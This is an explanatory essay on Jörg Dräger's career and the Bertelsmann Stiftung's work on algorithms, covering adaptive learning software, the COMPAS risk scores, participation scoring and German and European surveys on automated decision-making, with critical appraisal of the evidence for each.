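# Jörg Dräger and the Bertelsmann Stiftung on Algorithms and the Common Good

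## From physics and Hamburg politics to algorithms in the classroom, until 2016

Jörg Dräger (born 1968) is a German physicist and former politician who sat on the executive board of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh, from 2008 to 2021. He and his colleague Ralph Müller-Eiselt wrote two books about the effects of using software to sort people, one on digital education (2015) and one on algorithms in society (2019). They argue that algorithms can make access to education, work and health care fairer, provided that politicians and the public set the aims rather than engineers or companies. Dräger came to this argument through universities and schools, and his first examples are nearly all about learning.

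### Basic concepts

An algorithm is a list of defined steps that leads from an input to a set goal. To add fractions, for example, students learn to find a common denominator, convert both fractions and add the numerators. The steps alone rarely explain what happens to a person. An algorithmic system also includes the software, the data it runs on, and the people who choose its goal and act on its results. Automated decision-making, or ADM, means using such systems to make or prepare decisions about people. A personnel manager who picks from a list ranked by a program still makes the decision, at least formally, but the ranking has already determined much of the outcome.

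Participation (*Teilhabe*) is a person's real chance to take part in society, for example through education, work, health care and political life. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt later used it in *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines*, the English edition of their 2019 book, to separate software that needs public debate from software that does not. They counted spell checkers and a car-rental firm's fleet management as harmless, and systems that influence asylum procedures or prison sentences as needing debate. The common good (*Gemeinwohl*) is the interest of society as a whole, which they set against purely technical or commercial aims. A learning program could help every pupil who uses it and still harm the common good if only the children of well-off parents could use it.

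### Physicist, consultant, senator

Dräger studied physics in Hamburg and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Cornell University in New York State. According to the *About Me* page of his website, he worked for the management consultancy Roland Berger from 1996 and then ran the Northern Institute of Technology, a private institution of higher education in Hamburg, from 1998. In 2001, at 33, he became the city-state's senator for science, a ministerial post, without belonging to a party.

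He wanted universities to compete with one another under strong leadership. A commission he appointed delivered its advice in 2003. Its summary, *Kurzfassung der Kommissionsempfehlungen*, said that Hamburg's future depended on an internationally competitive position in research. The law that followed the same year set up university councils, which elected the university presidents. The state authority chose half of the council members. *Betrieb Hochschule* (2015), an article in hlz, the magazine of the Hamburg teachers' union GEW, describes this as a loss of democracy because the elected academic senates kept little more than a right to comment or confirm. According to GEW Hamburg, the Federal Constitutional Court found the law partly unconstitutional in late 2010.

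The restructuring also threatened whole subjects. One of Dräger's drafts would have cut the professorships in four humanities departments from 152 to 77.5 by 2012, according to a newspaper report that antropologi.info reproduced. In August 2004 the leadership and academic senate of the University of Hamburg jointly accused him of misusing an expert report and of overstepping his powers by treating its results as binding targets. They pointed out that such planning was the responsibility of the university council, which his own reform had created.

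Tuition fees met the widest resistance. More than 20,000 people demonstrated in June 2005, and the city parliament passed the fees a year later with the votes of the conservative CDU. At the University of Hamburg, 6,000 students, a fifth of the total, refused to pay, short of the third they had set as the threshold for a boycott. The coalition that took over in 2008 cut the fee to 375 euros and deferred payment. The university's *Stellungnahme zum neuen Studiengebührenmodell* (2008) records the disappointment of its president, Monika Auweter-Kurtz, with the new model. The fees ended in the winter of 2012/13. Dräger also had admirers. Auweter-Kurtz said in a university statement that she regretted his leaving and had found him highly reliable. The former mayor Klaus von Dohnanyi thought he was probably the city's most effective science senator since 1945.

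Dräger believed in these years, and throughout his later writing, that a public system has to measure its results. In a 2013 radio interview quoted on *Media*, a page of his website, he defended Germany's sixteen separate school systems only on condition that the states collect data and learn from one another.

### The foundation and the company behind it

On 1 July 2008 Dräger joined the board of the Bertelsmann Stiftung with responsibility for education. He also became head of the Centre for Higher Education Development (CHE), a reform institute that the foundation and the German Rectors' Conference had founded in 1994. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, founded in 1977, is an operating foundation, which means it designs and runs its own projects instead of giving grants. It is also the main shareholder of the media company Bertelsmann. When it announced Dräger's appointment, it described itself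 as the company's majority shareholder, politically non-partisan and independent of the company in its work.

Critics doubt that the separation is very strong. According to the union magazine hlz, the Hamburg law of 2003 reorganised the universities as the CHE favoured. If so, Dräger, as senator, put into law much of the programme of an institute he later led. In *Rezension* (2017), a review from the University of Vienna, Christian Swertz remarked that the market-friendly content of the 2015 book is unsurprising once one knows the authors' posts at the foundation. Burkard Chwalek, in bildung-wissen.eu's *Zehn Jahre „Digitale Bildungsrevolution“* (2025), described the book as at least partly a programme for opening schools as markets to digital companies. Its publisher, Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt, belonged to the Random House group and so to Bertelsmann.

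These critics object to an outlook they see the company and the foundation sharing, in which competition, measurement and private suppliers seem the natural solution to public education's problems. None of them documents an instruction from the company to the foundation, and the foundation claims independence only in that narrow sense. Formal separation between the two cannot settle the critics' objection, so the book's claims have to be judged on their evidence.

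### The promise of personalised learning

In *Die digitale Bildungsrevolution* ("The Digital Education Revolution"), Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2015) object that a child's success at school in Germany depends mostly on the parents' money, ambition and education. They see ordinary lessons as part of the cause. If a teacher with a mixed class keeps explaining fractions until every pupil understands them, the others get bored. The teacher therefore has to move on, families who can afford a tutor hire one, and the other children who need help fall behind. Software that adapts to each pupil, they argue, would give every child something like a tutor.

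Dräger expected teachers to stay in the classroom. In a 2016 radio interview, he estimated that they spend 20 percent of their time with individual children and 80 percent talking to the whole class, and said he wanted to reverse the proportion. If a video explains the Pythagorean theorem, he argued, the teacher has time for a child whose parents are getting divorced. In the book's preface, empathy, trust and morals likewise remain mainly the responsibility of people.

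Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2015) condensed the book into an article for the weekly *Die Zeit*, *Humboldt gegen Orwell*. They took their hope from Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian reformer who wanted education for all as the basis of a self-determined life, and their fear from George Orwell's surveillance state. Their opening example, on access, is the Stanford course on artificial intelligence that Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig put online free of charge in 2011. More than 160,000 people enrolled and 23,000 passed. None of the 248 with top marks came from Stanford, whose best student finished 413th.

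Chwalek points out that, by the same figures, about six in seven did not finish, and that nobody would celebrate a school with that record. The comparison is a little unfair, since enrolling cost nothing and many people may only have been curious. But the ranking also proves less than the book claims. Among 23,000 self-selected finishers from all over the world, some will beat the best of one campus class, however good that class is. The book concedes that such courses are too demanding for most people, which is why it puts more weight on personalisation.

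### How the programs work, and what the numbers show

The New York example comes from the David A. Boody School in Brooklyn, where 80 percent of pupils receive a free lunch because their families are poor. The programme, New Classrooms, puts about ninety children into one room that takes up a whole floor. They learn mathematics by rotating between stations. Some watch videos or use learning software, while others work in groups or talk to a teacher. At the end of the day, each child takes a short online test. Overnight, a central computer in Manhattan uses the answers to work out which children need to go over something again and which method suits each of them best. In the morning, large screens on the walls show everyone's plan for the day.

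The article reports that the school's sixth-graders scored just below the average of comparable schools before the programme, and that New Classrooms pupils now learn almost one and a half times as much in a year as the national average. These figures cannot serve as a before-and-after comparison, because the first measures attainment at one school against similar schools, and the second measures the progress of the programme's pupils against the whole country. The article mentions no control group. The programme also changed the room, the grouping and the teachers' work at the same time, so even a real gain would not show that the overnight algorithm had caused it.

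Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, which had about ten thousand students, used a program named Degree Compass to recommend courses to them, much as Amazon recommends books. The software compared a student's courses and exam results with those of earlier students, drawing on more than 500,000 data points. It also checked the degree rules and the student's timetable, including commitments such as a job on Tuesdays. It then suggested courses, with the probability of passing each one and a predicted final grade. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt thought this was most valuable for students whose parents had not been to university and who had no one at home to ask.

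Of the students who follow the advice, 90 percent pass, but the article does not give the pass rate for those who don't follow it. If 88 percent of them passed too, the program would have added almost nothing. A program that recommends courses a student will probably pass can also raise the pass rate by steering people towards easier courses. A cautious student may then never try the subject that would have led to a better career.

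In the third case, the software selects people rather than advising them. Knack, a Silicon Valley start-up, had job applicants play *Wasabi Waiter*, a game set in a sushi bar. The guests' faces show sadness, joy or anger, and the player has to bring each guest the dish whose label matches the mood. As more guests arrive, with more kinds of feeling, the player must choose whom to serve first. The software records when applicants hesitate, what they prioritize and whether they learn from mistakes. It uses this to assess each applicant's personality, then compares the result with the job description and the employer's experience with its existing employees. The whole process takes about twenty minutes.

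The two authors welcomed the game because it ignores diplomas and connections. They described the program as an emotionless observer and its forecasts as very precise, but gave no error rate. If the program judges applicants by the experience with existing employees, and managers used to hire people like themselves, it can learn their preference and apply it to every applicant. Dräger recognized that the method would unsettle people. In a newspaper interview in September 2015, he called it global justice that an applicant from an emerging economy could overtake a graduate with a classic Western education in twenty minutes. He added that the graduate would wonder what all the years of work had been for.

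The entrepreneur Arndt Kwiatkowski launched Bettermarks, a more modest program used in German classrooms, in Berlin in 2008. It works like an interactive maths book. The software first assesses what a pupil can do, then picks suitable exercises from more than 100,000 and adjusts the difficulty according to the answers. The 2015 book describes Max, a sixth-grader who has to add 2/7 and 11/14 and types 13/21. He has added the numerators and then the denominators, a common mistake that the program can recognise. It displays a hint not to do that and to find the common denominator, followed by a second hint that he may then write both numerators over a single fraction bar. The correct answer is 4/14 + 11/14 = 15/14. His classmate Paula, who finished long before him, has moved on to more advanced problems. The teacher can look through everyone's homework before the lesson, and when she sees that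 many pupils have trouble reducing fractions, she goes over it with the whole class.

The 2019 book returns to Bettermarks with a class of 27 at a Hamburg secondary school. Its teacher, Elke Stuthmann, uses the program in lessons only every other week but regularly for homework, and she also selects exercises herself. She reports that the strongest pupils work two to three times as fast as the others, that the weaker ones feel less alone with their homework, and that the program raises motivation and eases the fear of mathematics. This is one teacher's experience, without test scores or a comparison class. About 200 German schools used the program in 2015, and 400 did by the 2018 edition of Dräger and Müller-Eiselt. Uruguay's government had decided to use it in all public schools. These figures show that ministries and schools wanted the program, but they don't measure whether children learned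 more from it.

The authors acknowledged this weakness in their 2015 preface, writing that there were few empirical findings on digital education, let alone long-term studies. They repeated the sentence in the preface of October 2018. Swertz goes further and argues that adaptive systems work only for narrow, standardised content and have failed for decades everywhere else. He cites a 2006 book by the e-learning researcher Rolf Schulmeister and a 2014 project of his own group. Fractions are such content, so even if Bettermarks does all that its makers promise, that is little evidence that adaptive systems can teach essay writing or history. Swertz objects that the pupils in these examples follow individual paths to a goal they had no part in setting, but he does not object to algorithms in teaching as such.

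After ten years, Chwalek judges the revolution more harshly, concluding that it delivered neither fairer chances nor more joy in learning. But he argues from general trends, such as longer screen time, falling school performance and the retreat from digital teaching in Scandinavia and Estonia. He himself calls these a strong indication, not proof, and they don't isolate the effect of a program like New Classrooms or Bettermarks.

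### The transparent learner

A program needs detailed data about a pupil to choose the next exercise. The 2015 book describes the American company Knewton, whose software stores every mouse click, keystroke and abandoned page, and which claimed to predict a learner's final course grade. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt used the phrase "gläserner Lerner" (glass learner). They feared that data would be kept longer than needed and fall into the wrong hands, and that people would be reduced to probabilities, with a computer's forecast deciding their education. In the worst case, they wrote, digital learning would increase inequality, because children from less educated homes might make poorer use of their devices.

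The danger and the benefit come from the same data. Swertz finds the book inconsistent on this point, because it recommends a series of systems that rely on correlations and then warns of spurious correlations near the end. A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. A student who reads that the chance of passing is low may avoid the course, and then nobody will find out whether the forecast was wrong.

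The remedies in the *Zeit* article are uneven. For expansion the authors had a detailed list:

- wireless internet in every school, at several hundred million euros a year
- training for whole teaching staffs
- credit for online lectures in professors' teaching loads, and for online courses in students' degrees
- clearer rules on liability and copyright
- venture capital for education start-ups

The article devotes one sentence to data protection, calling for a legal framework that gives people more control over their data, while the book devotes a chapter to the subject. The article does not address who should check a prediction, how a pupil could contest it, or who decides what the software should aim for. Dräger took up the last question in a talk at the ASU+GSV Summit, an education-technology conference, where he said "it's time we learn how to educate an algorithm." He argued that automated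 decisions already shape learning for millions of people and have to correspond to society's values.

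## The Ethics of Algorithms project and its surveys, from 2017

In November 2016 the computer scientist Katharina Zweig gave a lunchtime talk at the Bertelsmann Stiftung about algorithms and participation. Zweig argued in *Algorithmen und Teilhabe* (2016) that most algorithms are harmless, because people soon notice mistakes in software for offices, logistics or industrial robots. She worried about programs that rank people. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 offenders will commit another crime, and that when a program compares someone who will reoffend with someone who won't, it ranks the first person higher three times out of four. If a court acts on the 200 highest scores, it may still be wrong about half of them, because far more people will not reoffend than will. Zweig proposed an independent testing body, an "algorithm TÜV" named after the organisations that inspect German cars. She also wanted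 each program to have a package insert, like a medicine's, that lists its purpose, assumptions and side effects.

The foundation began its own work the following year with what it called an exploration of "participation in times of algorithms and big data", and by May 2018 the project was called Ethics of Algorithms. Dräger's co-author Ralph Müller-Eiselt and his colleague Konrad Lischka ran it from the foundation's task force on digitalisation. In the preface to the first working paper, Lischka and Klingel's *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* (2017) ("When Machines Judge People"), they explained why Germany should have the debate now. German courts used no risk forecasts, and only 60 of the country's 1,000 largest companies had selected applicants using computers in 2016, so Germany could still learn from mistakes abroad, especially in the United States. They wanted to discuss whether to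 use such systems at all in some areas. Where a society has decided to share risks, they wrote, software must not put them back on individuals.

Dräger was responsible for the project on the executive board, but others wrote its working papers. He and Müller-Eiselt signed the foreword to Fischer and Petersen's *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (2018), a survey of German opinion. They warned that errors in automated decisions usually affect many people at once. They called for more knowledge, a factual debate and effective control, so that the public would weigh up the technology and accept it rather than respond with ignorance and great scepticism. They evidently expected people who learned more to object less, but the survey only partly supports this.

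### Nine cases, nine needs for action

Lischka and Klingel examined nine uses of ADM, most of them American, and drew one need for action from each.

| Need for action | What can go wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Make forecasts falsifiable | The operators discover only some kinds of error | Reoffending forecasts in court |
| Ensure proper use | An authority uses the system differently from what its developers intended | Crime forecasts about individuals |
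| Find a suitable remedy | A more efficient step hides the question whether the whole approach is right | Forecasts of lead poisoning |
| Measure concepts correctly | Poverty or inequality is hard to turn into a number | Poverty maps from satellite photos |
| Evaluate thoroughly | Use spreads before anyone has examined the consequences | Automatic face recognition |
| Keep a variety of systems | A few programs dominate and people cannot avoid them | Online personality tests for job applicants |
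| Allow outside checks | Secrecy prevents a debate about fairness | University places in France |
| Watch the social effects | Even limited use changes its surroundings in complex ways | Crime forecasts about places |
| Prevent misuse | Companies use easily available scores for unsuitable purposes | Credit scores in the United States |

The court case concerns COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that forecasts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It uses the answers to 137 questions, taken from police files and a questionnaire. Defendants have to say, for example, whether a parent was ever in prison and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. The judge sees a score from 1 to 10, which compares the defendant with 7,381 offenders from American prisons. A score of 8 means that the defendant is comparable to the eighth tenth of that group, not that the risk is 80 percent.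 In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to evading the police in a car that someone had earlier used in a shooting. The judge sentenced him to eight and a half years and explained that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community.

The investigative organisation ProPublica checked the scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Of those forecast to commit a violent crime, only 20 percent were charged with one within two years. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high score and not reoffend. Defenders of the program replied that Black defendants reoffended more often overall, so the difference in scores did not prove bias.

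Both sides can be right about the numbers, as an example with two groups of 100 defendants shows. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. A program flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend, so its flags are correct 60 percent of the time in both groups. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, or 40 percent, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 percent. The program could equalize these error rates only by finding a smaller share of the reoffenders in one group or by making its flags less reliable there. Lischka and Klingel wanted a public debate, before a court uses such a program, about which kind of fairness should count, since otherwise a programmer decides.

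They chose the case mainly because nobody can check some of the forecasts, just as nobody learns whether a student put off a course by a prediction would have passed it. The court discovers its mistakes about the people it releases but not about those it locks up. Prison may also bring people into new criminal circles and make a later offence more likely, which then seems to confirm the forecast. Lischka and Klingel suggested that the same high score could lead to probation with intensive support instead of prison, so that people would have a chance to prove the forecast wrong.

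In Chicago, the problem lay with the authority that used the software. The city's Strategic Subject List estimated a person's risk of becoming involved in crime. Its developers meant it for prevention, but Krüger and Lischka reported in *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (2018) ("So That Machines Serve People") that it ended up being used to investigate crimes. Better accuracy would not have helped, because a good forecast of who may need help is not evidence of who committed an offence.

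The nine cases show that these mistakes can happen, but not how common they are. Lischka and Klingel chose each case to illustrate one problem, and acknowledged that several problems often occur together.

### Scoring the effect on participation

No authority could examine every program this closely. Vieth and Wagner (2017), in *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* ("Calculated Participation"), therefore offered a quick way to decide which systems to examine first. They begin with two filters: whether the software is a digital decision system, and whether it evaluates people. Each filter counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Seven criteria follow, each worth between 0 and 2 points, in steps of half a point. The formula is:

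score = filter 1 × filter 2 × (sum of the seven criteria)

The scale runs from 0 to 14. A high score means a large possible effect on participation, for better or worse. Predictive policing, which forecasts crime so that the police can plan their patrols, passes both filters and receives these points:

| Criterion | What it asks | Points and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | How powerful is the operator, and does it have rivals? | 2: the police have a monopoly on force |
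| Dependence | Can people do without the service or switch to another? | 2: everyone depends on security |
| Self-determination | Do the human users really decide? | 0.5: officers keep at least some freedom |
| Adaptation | Do people treat the result as an authority or adjust to it? | 1: some adjustment is likely |
| Reach | How many people does it affect? | 1: only pilot projects in some cities so far |
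| System change | Does it alter the principles of its surroundings, such as solidarity? | 2: it could change police work fundamentally |
| Discrimination | Could it put certain groups at a disadvantage? | 2: it could reduce discrimination or entrench it |

The total is 10.5. A spell checker is also a digital decision system, but it does not evaluate people, so one of its factors is 0 and its score is therefore 0. Vieth and Wagner gave 7.5 points to online platforms that distribute work and 2.5 to car insurance that tracks how customers drive. In the preface, Müller-Eiselt and Lischka guessed that many readers would find the insurance more threatening than the police software. The scores put the two in the opposite order. The method is useful because people who apply it have to give reasons for such a feeling.

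The scores are less reliable than they look. The police program in the preface's example forecasts burglaries street by street, so it evaluates people only indirectly. If a strict examiner answered no to the second filter for that reason, the score would fall from 10.5 to 0. A criterion also gets 0 points if nobody can judge it quickly, so a system can appear harmless because too little is known about it. The work platforms received 0 for reach for this reason, although their true reach might have been worth 2 points, which would have raised their total to 9.5.

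Vieth and Wagner said that the method could only compare systems and that no particular score marked a system as important. They nevertheless called 10.5 very high and suggested that a system scoring 2.5 might not need closer examination. Their idea of using the score in workshops is more convincing. If a police officer and a resident of a heavily patrolled district give different points for discrimination, they at least know what to discuss.

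### Proposals in four fields

Lischka and Julia Krüger, a freelance social scientist, then collected proposals for what governments, companies and citizens could do. They sorted the proposals by four questions: whether a system's goals are good for society, whether it achieves them, whether there is enough variety, and whether the state and citizens are competent to act.

New York's program for assigning pupils to secondary schools is the clearest example of the difference between a good goal and a working system. *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, a shorter version of Krüger and Lischka's paper, reports that the number of pupils without a place fell from 31,000 to 3,000 in the program's first year. The city's budget office praised the program for giving many more pupils a school they wanted, but doubted whether fulfilling wishes was the best goal. Pupils with below-average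 marks mostly chose schools with below-average ratings, and both were more common in poorer districts. The program could therefore do what the city had asked and still leave children's chances tied to their neighbourhood. Krüger and Lischka found both goals defensible and wanted as many citizens as possible to help choose between them.

To make such a choice possible, they proposed that operators document their goals and the interests behind them, tell people that a system has assessed them, and describe the expected consequences. They modeled this on environmental impact assessments for building projects. They also proposed that people affected by a system take part in its development, as patients' representatives already do in some medical research, and that developers adopt a professional code of ethics.

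The two authors acknowledged weaknesses in some of these ideas. The EU's data protection regulation requires companies to explain the logic and effects of certain automated decisions, but they doubted it would work because it has so many exceptions. They also found many demands for transparency too general, since it is often unclear whether a demand covers only decisions about a person, such as a loan, or also social networks and shopping platforms that influence what people see.

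They were more impressed by a proposal from the Oxford Internet Institute, the counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the result. A bank could tell a rejected applicant how much more income they would have needed to get the loan. The applicant then knows what to aim for, but not whether the income limit is reasonable or whether the bank applies it to everyone. Only someone who can look at all the decisions together can answer those questions.

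New York used software to rate its teachers until a court stopped it because the results were "arbitrary and capricious". To check whether such systems achieve their goals, Krüger and Lischka wanted better test methods, documentation of data quality, a legal basis for outside checks, procedures for objecting to a result, public supervision, and support for watchdog groups. Their English summary, *What strategies are needed to ensure machines serve humankind?*, also mentions quality seals for data and a right for federal anti-discrimination agencies to bring class actions. Such actions would help people who cannot recognise discrimination from their own case alone.

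Variety matters because one program can be copied across an industry at almost no cost. If most employers buy the same one, an applicant it wrongly rejects has few other places to apply. Krüger and Lischka therefore proposed open training data, public purchasing that favours different suppliers, and support for software that serves the common good. Variety works better for employers than for the state, since two defendants with the same record should not get different forecasts just because their courts bought different programs.

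Their last group of proposals is about competence. The state should check whether its laws still fit and should build up the expertise to regulate, and citizens should learn where algorithms affect them. The foundation published a survey in the same month on how much citizens had to learn.

### What people knew and wanted

The Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, interviewed 1,221 people aged 16 and over in person between 5 and 18 January 2018. Interviewers first asked people what came to mind when they heard the word "algorithm". 45 percent had no clear answer, and 12 percent gave a broadly correct definition. After the interviewers explained the term, 72 percent remembered having heard it. Ten percent said they knew fairly exactly how algorithms work, and another 31 percent said they had a rough idea.

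People knew least about the uses with the most serious consequences. When they received 16 cards describing uses of algorithms, 55 percent said they had known about personalised advertising, 35 percent about the preselection of job applicants, and 18 percent about forecasts of reoffending. Thirty-six percent said decisions based on algorithms brought more risks than opportunities, 18 percent said they brought more opportunities, and 46 percent were undecided. Fischer and Petersen noted that about 10 percent of respondents are usually undecided in such surveys, and 20 percent at most.

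Respondents had much firmer opinions about who should decide. They saw two figures with speech bubbles. One preferred to have algorithms judge people because they were objective and the same for everyone. The other felt uneasy about computers making such decisions, even objective ones, and preferred humans. Only 6 percent agreed with the first figure and 79 percent with the second. Of the respondents, 63 percent supported stricter controls and 73 percent favoured a ban on decisions that algorithms make alone. Only 10 percent also wanted to ban algorithms that merely support a human decision.

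*What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019) reports a survey of the whole European Union. Dalia Research questioned 10,960 people online in September 2018, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *What Europe knows about Algorithms* (2019). Fewer than half were familiar with algorithms and 8 percent knew much about them, the Bertelsmann Stiftung reported in *Europeans mostly unfamiliar with how algorithms affect them*. Most accepted automatic decisions in technical matters such as spell-checking or navigation, but 64 percent were uncomfortable with computers making decisions about them without a human. That is close to the German result, although the German question was about a ban rather than discomfort.

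Part of the ignorance comes from the word "algorithm". Fischer and Petersen had chosen it over "artificial intelligence" so that people would not imagine software as clever as a human. In a September 2019 online survey of 1,065 people in Germany for the Max-Planck-Institut für Bildungsforschung, 86 percent knew the term "artificial intelligence" and 58 percent knew "computer algorithms". People who have nothing to say about algorithms may therefore still have views on a computer that selects job applicants.

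Allensbach repeated the German survey in personal interviews with 1,090 people between 6 and 20 January 2022, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022). Julia Gundlach, who worked on the project's successor at the foundation, gave the main results in *Do we need more artificial intelligence oriented towards the common good?*, an interview with the Bavarian research institute bidt. The share of people who claimed exact or rough knowledge had risen from 41 to 60 percent. More than 40 percent still had no clear opinion on whether opportunities or risks prevailed, and more of the others saw risks prevailing than opportunities. Either people overestimated what they had learned, or knowing how algorithms work does not tell them whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The interviews took place ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak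 evidence of opinion in 2026, after years of everyday chatbot use.

### How much such opinions can show

Fischer and Petersen described most of the opinions in their survey as spontaneous reactions, and they had tested this with an experiment. Half of the respondents saw the 16 cards before estimating how strongly algorithms would influence their daily life in ten years, and the other half saw them afterwards. Of those who had just spent a few minutes on the cards, 61 percent expected a strong or very strong influence, compared with 48 percent of those who had not yet seen them.

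The 73 percent support for a ban is also hard to take literally. In the same survey, 57 percent thought that a computer could manage the space in a warehouse alone. The two figures add up to 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of respondents must have supported a ban on decisions by algorithms alone while also accepting one such decision. They probably took the ban to mean decisions about people. The figure is good evidence that people want a human involved in important decisions, but it does little to support any particular law. The interview also offered other popular measures, such as a right to a second opinion and an algorithm TÜV, and people can easily agree to all of them when nobody mentions what they would cost or how they might conflict.

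Respondents with at least a rough idea of how algorithms work supported almost all the proposed controls slightly more often than average, so ignorance does not explain the wish for control. They also agreed more often with both positive and negative statements, and were less likely to reject the use of algorithms altogether. Fischer and Petersen concluded that better understanding leads to less rejection, but their survey found only a correlation. People who like technology may read more about it, and a positive attitude to technical progress was the strongest influence on opinions about algorithms.

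Fischer and Petersen were also too quick to call some of the resistance irrational. Forty percent of respondents did not want a computer even to make suggestions in diagnosing diseases, 49 percent in preselecting applicants, and 54 percent in forecasting reoffending. Fischer and Petersen thought such reactions could hardly be explained rationally, since a suggestion might prevent an arbitrary decision or a wrong diagnosis. But in the foundation's first working paper, Lischka and Klingel had warned that people may take a program's forecast for more objective than other information and stop questioning it. Someone who expects judges to follow such forecasts therefore has a good reason to oppose their use in court.

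## The 2019 book and Dräger's case for political control of algorithms

In *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen*, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2019) turned the project's research into an argument for general readers, with more than 40 cases. Four colleagues contributed, including Sarah Fischer and Anita Klingel, who had co-written the opinion survey and the first working paper. The foundation's press published the English edition in March 2020.

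The argument begins with human error. People have more information than they can handle, decide inconsistently and discriminate without noticing. In New York City, the strictest judge demanded bail more than twice as often as the most lenient one. The two authors thought this might reflect the judges' attitudes, but also their workload, since judges had only a few minutes for each decision.

Software can make up for such weaknesses, but it also makes errors of its own. In a February 2020 lecture, *Wir und die Algorithmen*, Müller-Eiselt (2020) traced these errors to discriminatory goals, distorted training data and faulty implementation. He paired each strength of algorithms with a failure. Recruiters hire people who share their hobbies, such as golf or sailing. A program without such preferences could choose interviewees more fairly, but it can also shut some applicants out of the labour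 market entirely. An automated language test can help an overloaded authority check where an applicant for residence comes from, but native speakers may fail it.

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt then argue that people make algorithms and set their goals, so people have to decide which interests and values the algorithms serve. The standard should be what makes sense for society rather than what is technically possible. This argument alone doesn't justify political control, since private businesses also set goals without a vote in parliament. Their reason for political control is that some programs affect basic rights, by helping to decide who goes to prison, which school a child attends or who receives state support. People cannot easily avoid such decisions, and they disagree about what the decisions should achieve.

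The book accused German politicians of neglecting this task. President Obama had asked a commission for recommendations on AI in early 2016, while the German government adopted its 3-billion-euro strategy only in autumn 2018. When politicians did act, according to the book, they thought mostly about the economy.

### Who has to take the long way round?

A navigation program shows how a technical choice can become a political one. Suppose a motorway is closed and traffic can keep moving only if some cars take a short detour and others a long one. A programmer who cares about the environment might send economical cars the long way and gas guzzlers the short way to save fuel overall, but the owners of expensive luxury cars would then arrive first. A programmer who cares about fairness would probably draw lots, which uses more fuel.

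In an invented example, the short detour is 10 kilometres long, the long one is 20, and each has room for 50 of the 100 cars. Fifty cars use 5 litres per 100 kilometres and the other fifty use 15.

| Rule | Economical cars | Gas guzzlers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economical cars take the long way | 50 litres | 75 litres | 125 litres |
| Drivers draw lots (on average) | 37.5 litres | 112.5 litres | 150 litres |
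| Gas guzzlers take the long way | 25 litres | 150 litres | 175 litres |

Giving everyone equal chances uses 25 litres more fuel than the greenest rule. A better programmer could calculate the difference more exactly but still couldn't say whether equal chances are worth the extra fuel. Even people who agree that fairness matters most might choose different rules. The authors assume that cars that use a lot of fuel are luxury cars, but some are old vans whose owners cannot afford a new one.

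The question already arises with real navigation programs, because the fastest route may lead through residential streets. In some places, citizens' groups want to close streets to through traffic so that route planners stop suggesting them. This would change the software's recommendations without changing its code or goal. Political control of algorithms may therefore require fewer new powers than one might expect.

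Müller-Eiselt made the same point with the example of a hospital program that assigns patients to beds. It could be designed to fill as many beds as possible, maximise what the hospital can bill to insurers, give patients the best care or improve the hospital's reputation. He did not want programmers and data scientists to choose among these goals.

### Nine effects and one well-measured child

The middle of the book sorts its cases by nine effects. Four concern individuals, four concern society as a whole, and one concerns how people relate to each other. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt name a benefit and a risk for each.

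| Level | Effect | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personalisation | Services fit a person's needs | Manipulation |
| Individual | Access | More people can get what they need to take part in society | Exclusion of weaker people |
| Individual | Empowerment | People can do more | An algorithmic arms race |
| Individual | Freedom | More time for what people like or do well | A reckless pursuit of productivity |
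| Society | Control | More accurate checks on the use of state services | Too much state intervention |
| Society | Distribution | More efficient use of scarce resources | Use of software for the wrong purpose |
| Society | Prevention | Healthier and safer communities | Weaker solidarity |
| Society | Justice | Fairer decisions | More inequality and discrimination |
| Social life | Connection | Stronger cohesion | Polarisation |

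The map covers cases chosen with the help of Vieth and Wagner's scoring method, which favours systems that could have a large effect on participation. It therefore shows where algorithms matter, but not how often the benefits outweigh the risks.

Besides Bettermarks, the book's example of personalisation is Felix, a ten-year-old Californian with type 1 diabetes. His doctors wanted his parents to measure his blood sugar three times a day for a week and calculate an average insulin dose from the 21 results. His mother, the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming, instead recorded his meals, pulse, blood sugar and activity, and within four weeks wrote a program to look for patterns. His pulse and blood sugar rose after breakfast on weekdays, especially Tuesdays, although he ate the same at weekends. He was afraid of his new preschool, especially the maths lessons on Tuesdays. Ming now adjusts the dose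 through an insulin pump connected to the internet, and the periods of dangerously high blood sugar have fallen by almost half.

Nobody disputes the goal in this case, so it needs no public debate about values. Access to the treatment is less straightforward, because few children have a mother who, like Felix's, can write the program and feels confident enough to overrule the doctors. Ming complained that making such treatment more widely available took ten years.

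### Police, courts and welfare in New York

The first chapter takes its cases from New York City, where public authorities already used algorithms widely. Police software compared the crime history of each district with current reports and marked squares 100 to 200 metres wide where burglary or car theft was likely in the next few hours. Officers patrolled these squares instead of driving the same route every day.

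Murders in the city fell by 80 percent within 20 years, to about 350 a year, and thefts and robberies fell by 85 percent. The book acknowledges that nobody can say exactly how much the software contributed. The comparison starts in the 1990s, when the city also introduced harsher penalties under its "zero tolerance" policy, so the figures are hardly evidence for the software.

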